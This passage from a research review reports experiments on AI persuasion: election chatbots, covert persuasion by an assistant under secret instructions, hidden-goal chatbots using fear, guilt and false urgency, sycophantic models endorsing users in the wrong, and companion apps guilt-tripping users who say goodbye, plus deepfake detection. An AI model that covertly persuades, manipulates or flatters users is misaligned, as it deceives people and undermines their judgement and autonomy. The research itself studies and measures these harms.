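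Views on a policy someone has barely considered may be easier to change than a choice between presidential candidates. On the day the *Science* paper came out, *Nature* published trials that Hause Lin and colleagues, including Rand, ran during national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American trial, 2,306 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100 and then discussed the election with a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes three rounds of messages in which the chatbot, instructed to remain respectful and factual, tailored its case to the participant's stated preferences. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

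The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, which Waldron puts at roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump according to Waldron, but 2.3 points according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. About a third of the overall effect remained a month later.

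In trials with 1,530 participants in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the effect may have been smaller among Americans because they had already heard so much about both candidates that new arguments added little. Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, presumably a less familiar subject than Trump, and the effect again reached double digits, which fits this explanation.

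Here too, much of the chatbot's effect seems to have come from citing facts. Science in Poland reports that when the researchers barred the chatbot from citing facts and data, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

In all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, although most claims on both sides were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged the claims, and its own political leanings could have distorted the result, but politically balanced groups of ordinary people reached the same result. Gordon Pennycook, a co-author, notes that studies have repeatedly found that right-leaning social media users also share more inaccurate information. The models may have picked up the imbalance from their training text. The result describes what these models produced when asked to argue for a candidate, not how truthful the candidates'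 own campaigns were.

### Chatbots against human persuaders

An effect of ten points is hard to judge without knowing how much a person could change someone's views in the same ten minutes. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found a language model more persuasive than online workers who had a financial incentive to succeed. Such workers are not professional persuaders, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with more skilled human persuaders. The humans and the models all typed to strangers on the same platform.

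| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, the debaters spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

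The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over the coached debaters. It seems that the AI did not argue better word for word, and that the contest favored it because the debaters and canvassers were typing instead of speaking.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the number of claims it could make, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. This probably explains much of the lead, but the figures don't fit perfectly. Judging by the paper's figures for their improvement, the coached debaters made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made 12.

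The chatbot's advantage extended to raising money. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised 21.3 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on responses to a new request.

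The effects on political attitudes faded too. When the researchers returned to participants from the other experiments after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining effect is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, but it is small enough that a single conversation would rarely decide a vote months later.

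*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with advertisements, which campaigns mostly rely on, in two experiments with 19,145 participants. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower in-state college fees, a pro-immigration video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points. But the video lasted no more than a minute, and a typical conversation ran to seven rounds and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so the advertisement may well have been more persuasive per minute of a voter's attention.

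Chen and colleagues also tested the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* trial, which was to use many facts. In their first experiment, it slightly raised the estimated effects of Claude, Gemini and Grok, but GPT-4.1's fell from 17.1 people in 100 to 12.7. The most persuasive instruction therefore depends on the model, and results from one generation of chatbots may not apply to the next.

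### Whether it helps to know the listener

People have worried about personalised persuasion at least since claims that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had targeted voters by personality in 2016. Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), point out that such targeting used to require someone to profile each person and then write the messages. Language models largely remove these two obstacles. But tailoring can only help if different people respond to different arguments, and researchers dispute how much they do.

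The findings on tailored messages look contradictory. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues found that people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to give slightly more to politicians who used such messages. A person one standard deviation more liberal than another would give about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician using liberal messages instead of conservative ones. Argyle and colleagues, by contrast, did not find tailored messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the *Science* trial, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving models information such as a participant's age, party and reasons for their view. Tailoring added an average of 0.4 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one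 point.

Much of the disagreement may come from what the studies compared. Matz and colleagues compared messages that suited a person with messages that suited somebody else, and a mismatched message could easily do worse than a generic one. They also measured ratings and donations, whereas the *Science* trial measured changes of view. And in a conversation, even a chatbot that starts with no information learns what its partner thinks after a message or two, so the "unpersonalised" chatbots were already adapting. The small gain therefore applies to a short profile supplied in advance. It is little evidence about an assistant that remembers a year of someone's worries, because none of these trials compared such an assistant with the same one without its memory.

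### Talking people out of false beliefs

Chatbots can also use their ready supply of facts to correct mistaken beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Pennycook and Rand published a trial in which a chatbot discussed a conspiracy theory with people who believed it and answered their reasons with evidence. The conversations reduced belief in the theory, and later trials repeated the result. Velez and colleagues cite a review in which such dialogues reduced belief by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, slightly more than the effect of their own openly persuasive conversation.

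According to Waldron, the dialogues also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. This counts against the worry that people were simply deferring to a machine they took to be objective, though they may have deferred to the supposed expert too.

In a University of Maryland thesis, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, Conway tested brief rebuttals from ChatGPT on people who believed that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election. They rarely changed their minds, even when the rebuttals were civil and personal. ChatGPT also drifted from its instructions and made unsupported claims. One thesis doesn't outweigh nine trials, but it suggests that short exchanges are less effective at changing beliefs tied to party loyalty and distrust of institutions.

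Another approach is to warn people about a false claim before they encounter it, which is called "prebunking". Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) used AI to draft prebunking articles about election rumours in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* reports that, among the voters tested, the articles reduced the loss of confidence in elections that rumours caused. The benefit was still measurable a week later and held across parties. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, July 2026) extended the tests to conversations with a chatbot. Confidence is an imperfect measure of success, since people ought to lose some of it when a report of misconduct is true.

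These are the most appealing uses of persuasive AI, but the same technique can be used for other purposes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that other researchers have used AI to persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. A debunking dialogue differs from these attempts if its claims are true, which depends on the model and on whoever instructs it.

### When people can talk about something else

In nearly all these trials, the researchers chose the subject and paid participants to discuss it. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher who was not involved in the election trials, told The Spokesman-Review that it would be very hard to get people even to engage with such chatbots outside experiments.

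In a 2026 study, Velez and colleagues recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a general-purpose assistant they had built, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject would come up naturally. The other groups had an unmodified assistant, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

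Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a yes-or-no vote, covert persuasion would change the vote of an estimated 1 person in 100.

The assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of its users had seen it do so. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert group still never saw the argument. Limited exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimate was only 0.068 standard deviations even after adjustment for people who never received the treatment. The remarks about basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.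 A passing comment in a chat about household bills is a much weaker treatment than the large amount of evidence presented in the other trials.

Users were also slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it, though their actual use didn't measurably fall. A company that pushed harder would probably provoke a stronger reaction. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a 2026 study by DiGiuseppe and Robison, suggests that the company's chatbot would also be less persuasive once people thought it was biased.

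Before relying on DeepSeek and Claude, Velez and colleagues tested both models on Prolific, where one open conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. Among the voters they recruited, the figure was 0.36. This difference bears on all the panel trials, because professional survey-takers may be easier to persuade than the voters campaigns want to reach. The two tests differed in other ways, though, so the gap isn't a clean measure.

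This trial doesn't prove that covert persuasion is harmless. The researchers gave the models deliberately restrained instructions, didn't train them to persuade, and tested only one issue. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. But the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject that touches on everyday money worries, so an ordinary company would often have had fewer chances to persuade users.

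It therefore matters how often people bring up politics themselves, which can be measured as a share of conversations or of people. Elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, according to Anthropic data cited by Velez and colleagues. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found in a British survey that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. These figures are compatible because a voter who asks a chatbot about politics once a year, among many other requests, adds very little to the first figure but would count in the second if they asked just before voting.

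### Whether a flood of facts is rational persuasion

Chatbots in these trials persuaded best with facts and evidence, and the successful instructions did not ask for flattery or guilt trips, which researchers have tested in other trials. This appears to be good news about human reasoning, but rational persuasion requires reasons that a person can inspect and reject. At full speed, the AI in the 2026 experiments made about 37 claims per conversation. In a conversation of the median length, 14 minutes, that is about one claim every 23 seconds, and the person also has to read the surrounding text and write replies.

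Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and were just as strongly associated with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot.

Whether this makes the persuasion manipulative depends partly on why more claims persuade more people, and the paper leaves three explanations open. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. In both cases, people are responding to reasons, even if some are false. Alternatively, people might treat the number of arguments itself as a sign of a strong case. A chatbot that benefits from this is exploiting a mental shortcut, because a long list is some evidence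 of a strong case when it comes from a human advocate, but very little when it comes from a machine that can produce one for any position.

There is some evidence against the third explanation. Psychologists have found that changes of mind based on less careful thought tend to fade faster, and the AI's effects lasted at least as well as those of slower human persuaders. But both had faded so much after five months that the comparison is only weak evidence.

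The accounts of manipulation in section 2 also apply differently to different parts of the process. A participant who knows that a chatbot is meant to change her mind is not under hidden influence in the ordinary sense, though if it gives her a false statistic, the falsehood is still hidden from her. A false statistic also introduces a mistake, as Noggle's account requires. Klenk's test, indifference to reasons, fits the reward model almost exactly, since the model picked the reply with the largest predicted effect and did not measure whether the reply was true. The instruction to supply facts is a less clear case, since a chatbot that followed it accurately would be offering evidence, as a good advocate does.

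Accuracy alone wouldn't be enough, because a political chatbot, like the bank's, could mislead people with selected true facts. A rival chatbot or a newspaper might supply the omitted facts, but someone who consults only one assistant won't see them.

Chatbots can also inform people without arguing for a side. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* reports trials with 2,858 people in which conversations with AI increased belief in true information and reduced belief in misinformation as much as searching the web did. This held across the models and instructions the researchers tried. The abilities that let a chatbot inform people about as well as a search engine can also let it persuade them with claims they can't check.

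Researchers could separate the two more clearly than any of these trials did by telling participants afterwards which of the chatbot's claims were false, showing them the strongest evidence it had left out, and measuring how much of the change in their views remained.

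## Trials of manipulative tactics and flattery on people

The most persuasive chatbots in the political trials argued from facts and evidence. Other researchers have tested methods that people more readily call manipulative, such as appeals to fear and guilt, advice with a hidden aim, and flattery.

### Appeals to fear and guilt

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In each country, one experiment concerned public policy, one an investment and one a health supplement. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject in one of three ways, and gave their view again:

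- Some talked to a model with a hidden goal, such as steering them towards the riskier of two funds, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
- Some talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
- Some turned over cards that favoured one side, without any AI.

The researchers then invited participants to act on their views, for example by signing a petition or investing a small bonus. The researchers explained afterwards that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

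A belief counted as "flipped" if a participant who began on the opposite side crossed the midpoint. It counted as "strengthened" if a participant who was neutral or already leaned in the intended direction moved at least half of the remaining distance. The table gives odds ratios compared with the cards, where 1 means no difference. The first figure in each pair is for the model told to manipulate, and the second for the model with only a hidden goal.

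| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46, 1.39 | 4.76, 3.53 | 1.04, 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10, 1.83 | 3.44, 3.05 | 1.42, 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34, 1.25 | 1.20, 1.16 | 1.07, 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25, 1.25 | 1.52, 1.38 | 1.16, 1.02 |

The largest ratio, 4.76, corresponds to 49% of people strengthening their belief after talking to the manipulative model, compared with 17% after reading the cards. Behaviour changed less than belief. In the finance experiments, 62% of people invested some of their bonus after talking to the manipulative model, compared with 52% after reading the cards. Petition-signing also rose, but the other differences in behaviour were small enough to be due to chance.

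In the health experiments, the model with only a hidden goal strengthened the beliefs of 50% of people, while the cards strengthened those of 58%. The paper suggests that Gemini's safety training may have made it stick closely to the information it had about the supplements, and participants did find it repetitive and less knowledgeable on this subject. The cards were also more persuasive here than in the other experiments, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. A low odds ratio can therefore result from a persuasive comparison condition.

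Results from India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to sign up for something or commit money. These comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, so they don't show that the AI influenced Indian participants more. Still, the differences mean that a test in one country, or of beliefs alone, can poorly predict what people elsewhere will do.

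No participants talked to a chatbot without a hidden goal, so the odds ratios show how much more a one-sided conversation influenced people than one-sided cards did. Some of that difference may not be due to manipulation. The paper suggests that talking to the model may have helped people understand the technical details of the investments.

### More tactics without more influence

Comparing the two models gives a better idea of what the manipulative tactics added. A language model searched the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on other sources of information, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other, but the two models had statistically indistinguishable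 effects on all four policy outcomes.

In the finance experiments, the instruction to manipulate did strengthen the beliefs of more people (49% compared with 42%), and in the health experiments it raised both measures of belief change. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it isn't known whether the number of cues explains these effects.

Some cues may have backfired. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the model might have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

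This is why, as noted in section 2, a process-based test (counting cues) and an outcome-based test (measuring belief change) can't replace each other. The eight cues also don't include selecting facts or inventing statistics, so the bank chatbot that leaves out the withdrawal fee would get a perfect score. Measuring belief change would flag that chatbot if it sold more plans, but it would also flag a chatbot that sold more by explaining the plans well.

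The cues are also hard to identify. The language model used to detect them was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set weighted towards borderline ones. On a small sample of the borderline examples, experts and ordinary people agreed with each other no more often than expected by chance.

Counting cues still helps show which instructions lead a model to manipulate. In conversations with simulated users, cues appeared in 1.9% of replies when the model only had to help the user decide, and in 22.3% when it had a hidden goal. A company that gives its chatbot a hidden goal could therefore cause a lot of fearmongering without asking for it. Simulated users drew out more than twice as many cues as real people did, which is a reason for caution about experiments that rely on them.

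### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

PUPPET, a study by Shen and colleagues, tested how a chatbot's hidden incentives affect people who ask it for advice. Its 1,035 participants, in Britain and the United States, each chose a realistic question about work, money, privacy, health or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten rounds. Some versions of the chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive, such as steering people towards sponsored products or making them emotionally dependent on it. Others had a helpful one, such as pointing out cheaper options or encouraging people to seek support offline, and the rest had none.

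The chatbot moved people about 10 points out of 100 in the intended direction when it had harmful incentives, but produced no detectable movement in the intended direction when it had helpful ones. As in the political trials, giving the chatbot a profile of the participant made no detectable difference.

Shen and colleagues conclude that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends. However, they attribute the gap between the harmful and helpful chatbots to people's starting views. Many people already agreed that they should rest more or protect their data, so the helpful chatbots had little room to move them. An experiment would need to start people equally far from both positions to show that harmful aims are inherently more persuasive.

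The study also tested whether the tactics in a conversation indicate how much it changed someone's mind. Shen and colleagues tried several existing methods of detecting manipulative language, and none tracked the belief shifts well. Language models did better when asked to predict a participant's final belief from the conversation. Their predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at about 0.4 to 0.5, which leaves around four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

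One reason may be that people don't agree on how to classify the tactics. Two trained annotators gave the same label to only 55% of the chatbot's messages. They agreed much more on how strongly the chatbot was pursuing a hidden incentive, although they rated only 17 conversations for this. A chatbot's goal may be easier to recognize than its tactics. Shen and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which a hidden objective alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological strategies. Inspecting a company's instructions to its chatbot might therefore reveal more than searching the chatbot's messages for tactics such as guilt trips.

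### Flattery and the feeling of being right

A chatbot can influence people by flattering them, even if it has no hidden goal. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average.

The paper's separate results suggest that this figure is a gap in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was zero. The models sided with the author 51% of the time. The models also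 endorsed 47% of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such endorsement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot over eight rounds.

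People who received approval felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 1.5 to 2 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1 to 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and by half a point in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

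Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A neutral, machine-like tone didn't weaken the chatbot's effect on their judgement, and neither did telling them that an AI had written the reply, although this made them trust it less.

The experiments have no neutral comparison because participants tended to read "neutral" replies as approval, so it is unclear how much the flattery raised people's confidence and how much the criticism lowered it. Some participants in the real conflicts may also have been right, and telling them so would have done them no harm. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because other people had already judged the behaviour to be wrong, but participants had no actual relationship to lose.

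The approving replies were also much less likely to mention the point of view of the other person in the quarrel.

### False certainty from true examples

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy.

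Rathje and colleagues found that the chatbots' one-sided facts made people more extreme, while their validation made the conversations enjoyable. If these effects can be separated, a chatbot could be warm to users while giving them the facts on both sides. But a company that tried to reduce sycophancy only by removing compliments would leave the one-sided facts, which are more harmful.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a puzzle to isolate the effect of a chatbot's choice of facts. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind the sequence. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, said how confident they were, and received another sequence from a chatbot.

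Most people start with a guess that is too narrow, such as "each number is two more than the last". The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both this guess and the true rule, so it can't expose the mistake, while 2, 8, 14 can. The researchers gave the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, different instructions for choosing sequences.

| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
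|---|---|---|
| Gave random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no instructions about choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no special instructions was about as unhelpful as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Participants became slightly more confident, although about 94% of them were wrong. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they realised that they hadn't.

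A fifth version praised people enthusiastically, without instructions about which sequences to give, and 11.8% of its users found the rule, so praise was not what made the ordinary chatbot unhelpful. The results agree with the Bayesian model in section 3, in which a chatbot can mislead even a perfectly logical user by selecting true evidence to suit them. However, the puzzle had no stakes, and people may defend a political belief very differently from a guess about numbers. Also, 16% of the random group dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, which could distort the comparison of confidence.

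### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and most earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what six popular ones do when a user says goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app replied with one of six manipulative tactics:

- It suggested that the user was leaving too soon.
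- It hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie it had just taken.
- It implied that it would suffer without the user.
- It pressed the user to explain why they were leaving.
- It ignored the goodbye and carried on talking.
- It wrote as if it could physically stop the user from going, for instance by grabbing their arm.

Five of the six companies' apps used such tactics, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). GPT-4o wrote the users' side of the conversations, although the paper's abstract calls the farewells "real". Each conversation had four exchanges before the goodbye. The audit shows how the apps responded to a plausible user, but they might respond differently to someone who has talked to them for months.

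The tactics can affect people only when they say goodbye. People did so in 12% to 23% of conversations in three other collections of chatbot data. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest, so the people who use these apps most may encounter the tactics most often.

In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies to people who said goodbye to a chatbot increased their engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People probably do very little in an app after deciding to leave, so this doesn't mean that they used it 14 times as much overall. De Freitas and colleagues found that people stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. Some wrote back to object to what the chatbot had said. The app's usage figures would count angry replies as engagement too.

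According to the abstract of a Harvard talk, also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, curiosity was less likely to keep people in the conversation if they suspected manipulation. The tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot was needy or coercive. A company thinking long term might therefore have a commercial reason to stop using the harshest tactics. But a hint about an unseen selfie may keep people talking and lose the company less goodwill.

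The audit can't establish whether the companies designed these replies. They might have written the tactics into the chatbots' instructions, rewarded the chatbots for long conversations, or used models that had learned clingy farewells from fiction. The answer matters under the definitions in section 2 that require intent.

### Why people prefer the flattering system

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. When participants could choose between response styles, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. After three weeks, users of the sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with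 their real social interactions.

People also easily mistake agreement for objectivity. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Participants in the *Science* experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and its effects were stronger on people who thought their adviser was objective. Someone who is sure they are right will expect a fair adviser to agree, and can't see the facts or viewpoints that the chatbot has left out.

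A chatbot can therefore win a user's approval through the same influence that the approval is supposed to check. If it has persuaded someone that they did nothing wrong in a quarrel, they will rate its advice highly for confirming that belief. Collecting ratings after the consequences are known, as with the hindsight ratings in section 4, helps only if the person can connect those consequences to the advice. Someone who never apologises may lose a friend and blame the friend instead of the advice.

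In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared approval with accuracy directly. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested how often each version answered factual questions correctly when a user kept pushing for another answer. About 400 people then either discussed policy with one version or used it to improve their emails.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Ratings from participants |
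|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than the others |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | Higher |
| Told to put agreement before accuracy | 8.7% | Not detectably different from the version with no instructions |

Participants had little chance to notice the difference in accuracy, because they discussed questions with no settled answer, such as whether a four-day week should be standard. But the same is true of much ordinary use, where people rate a chatbot without testing whether it would stand by a correct answer.

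The study also gives some support to a defence of flattery. The final emails were no better when people had used the accurate version, and the versions did not differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions. With only about 50 people using each version in each task, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, feeling respected is a benefit, and a chatbot that corrects someone coldly may also be treating them badly.

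People can also recognise flattery when researchers ask about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than restrained ones, by 2.3 standard deviations. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that people consider flattering chatbots unbiased, because the studies asked different questions. A person can notice that a chatbot is flattering them and still believe that it is right about them.

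Developers could learn more by asking users whether a reply agreed with them uncritically than by asking whether they liked it. Using the answers as a training reward would be riskier, since a model could improve its score by dropping obvious praise while still selecting facts that suit the user.

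## Experiments on fakes, cloned voices and machine-written propaganda

Three questions about a fake video are separate: whether people can tell it is fake, whether they believe what it says, and whether it still influences them once they know it is fake. Someone might mistake an AI-made clip of a glacier for real footage without forming any false belief about glaciers. Someone else might think less of a politician after watching a confession they know is a deepfake (AI-made or AI-altered media showing a real person doing or saying something they did not).

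### Spotting a fake

Detection tests usually mix real and fake items and ask people to label each one. The hit rate is the share of fakes that people call fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real items they call fake. The hit rate means little by itself, because a listener who hears 100 cloned voices and 100 real ones can catch every clone by calling all 200 fake.

| Invented listener | Clones called fake (hits) | Real voices called fake (false alarms) | Correct answers |
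|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything fake | 100 | 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Calls everything real | 0 | 0 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Is suspicious but hears no difference | 70 | 70 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Hears some difference | 70 | 30 | 140 of 200 (70%) |

Only the last listener shows any skill at telling real items from fake ones. When half the items are fake, accuracy near 50% is no better than guessing, however many fakes the person catches.

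Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people from two recordings of each speaker. They played single clips, averaging about five seconds, to 300 listeners. The listeners did better than chance, correctly identifying 60.8% of the clones and calling 32.6% of the real voices fake.

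A separate group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether both voices belonged to the same person, without knowing that any were artificial. They matched a clone to the real speaker about 80% of the time, but rarely matched two different people who sounded alike. This task is closer to a telephone scam, where the victim wonders who is calling and has no particular reason to suspect that the voice is artificial.

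More recent experiments cover current image and video generators. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, had 172 young adults each judge both faces and voices. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 Americans silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, used 87 viewers to compare different ways of making a video. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) includes results from 1,667 people who judged portraits.

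| Experiment | What people judged | Fakes caught | Real items called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Cloned voices | 60.8% | 32.6% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Cloned voices | 51% | 44% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Faces from Adobe Firefly | 57% | 26% |
| Xue and colleagues | Videos from three generators | 61.5% | 36.6% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3 videos made from a written prompt | 43% | 36% |
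| Sarfraz and colleagues | Videos animated from a still image | 79% | 36% |
| *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* | Portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 84.7% | 14.3% |

The Veo 3 result is the most worrying because viewers could hardly tell its videos from real ones. They called 43% of the Veo 3 videos fake, but also 36% of the real videos. The portraits were much easier. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices and found that accuracy varied widely but generally clustered around chance. The claim that people "can't detect AI" is therefore roughly right for good voice clones and the best video, but wrong for at least some portraits.

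These tests probably underestimate people's everyday ability to spot fakes in one way and overestimate it in another. Researchers often select convincing fakes. In Sarfraz and colleagues' study, for instance, designers made several clips for each condition and kept the best. But participants know that they are looking for fakes. Ivory and colleagues point out that their participants leaned towards answering "real" even so, and that people with no reason for suspicion may catch far fewer fakes.

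People are also poor judges of their own skill. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, the lowest-scoring quarter expected to get 59% of the answers right but got 45%. Overconfident participants were more willing to share clips they took to be real. This is only a correlation, and participants answered the question about sharing straight after judging whether the clip was real, which may have led them to connect the two.

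False alarms matter more when fakes are rare. If 50 videos in a feed of 1,000 were AI-made, a viewer with the average hit and false-alarm rates from the same experiment would catch about 31 of the fakes but also call about 348 real videos fake. More than nine in ten of the videos she called fake would be real. A real viewer would probably be less suspicious if she rarely saw fakes, but then she would also catch fewer of them.

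### Believing what a fake says

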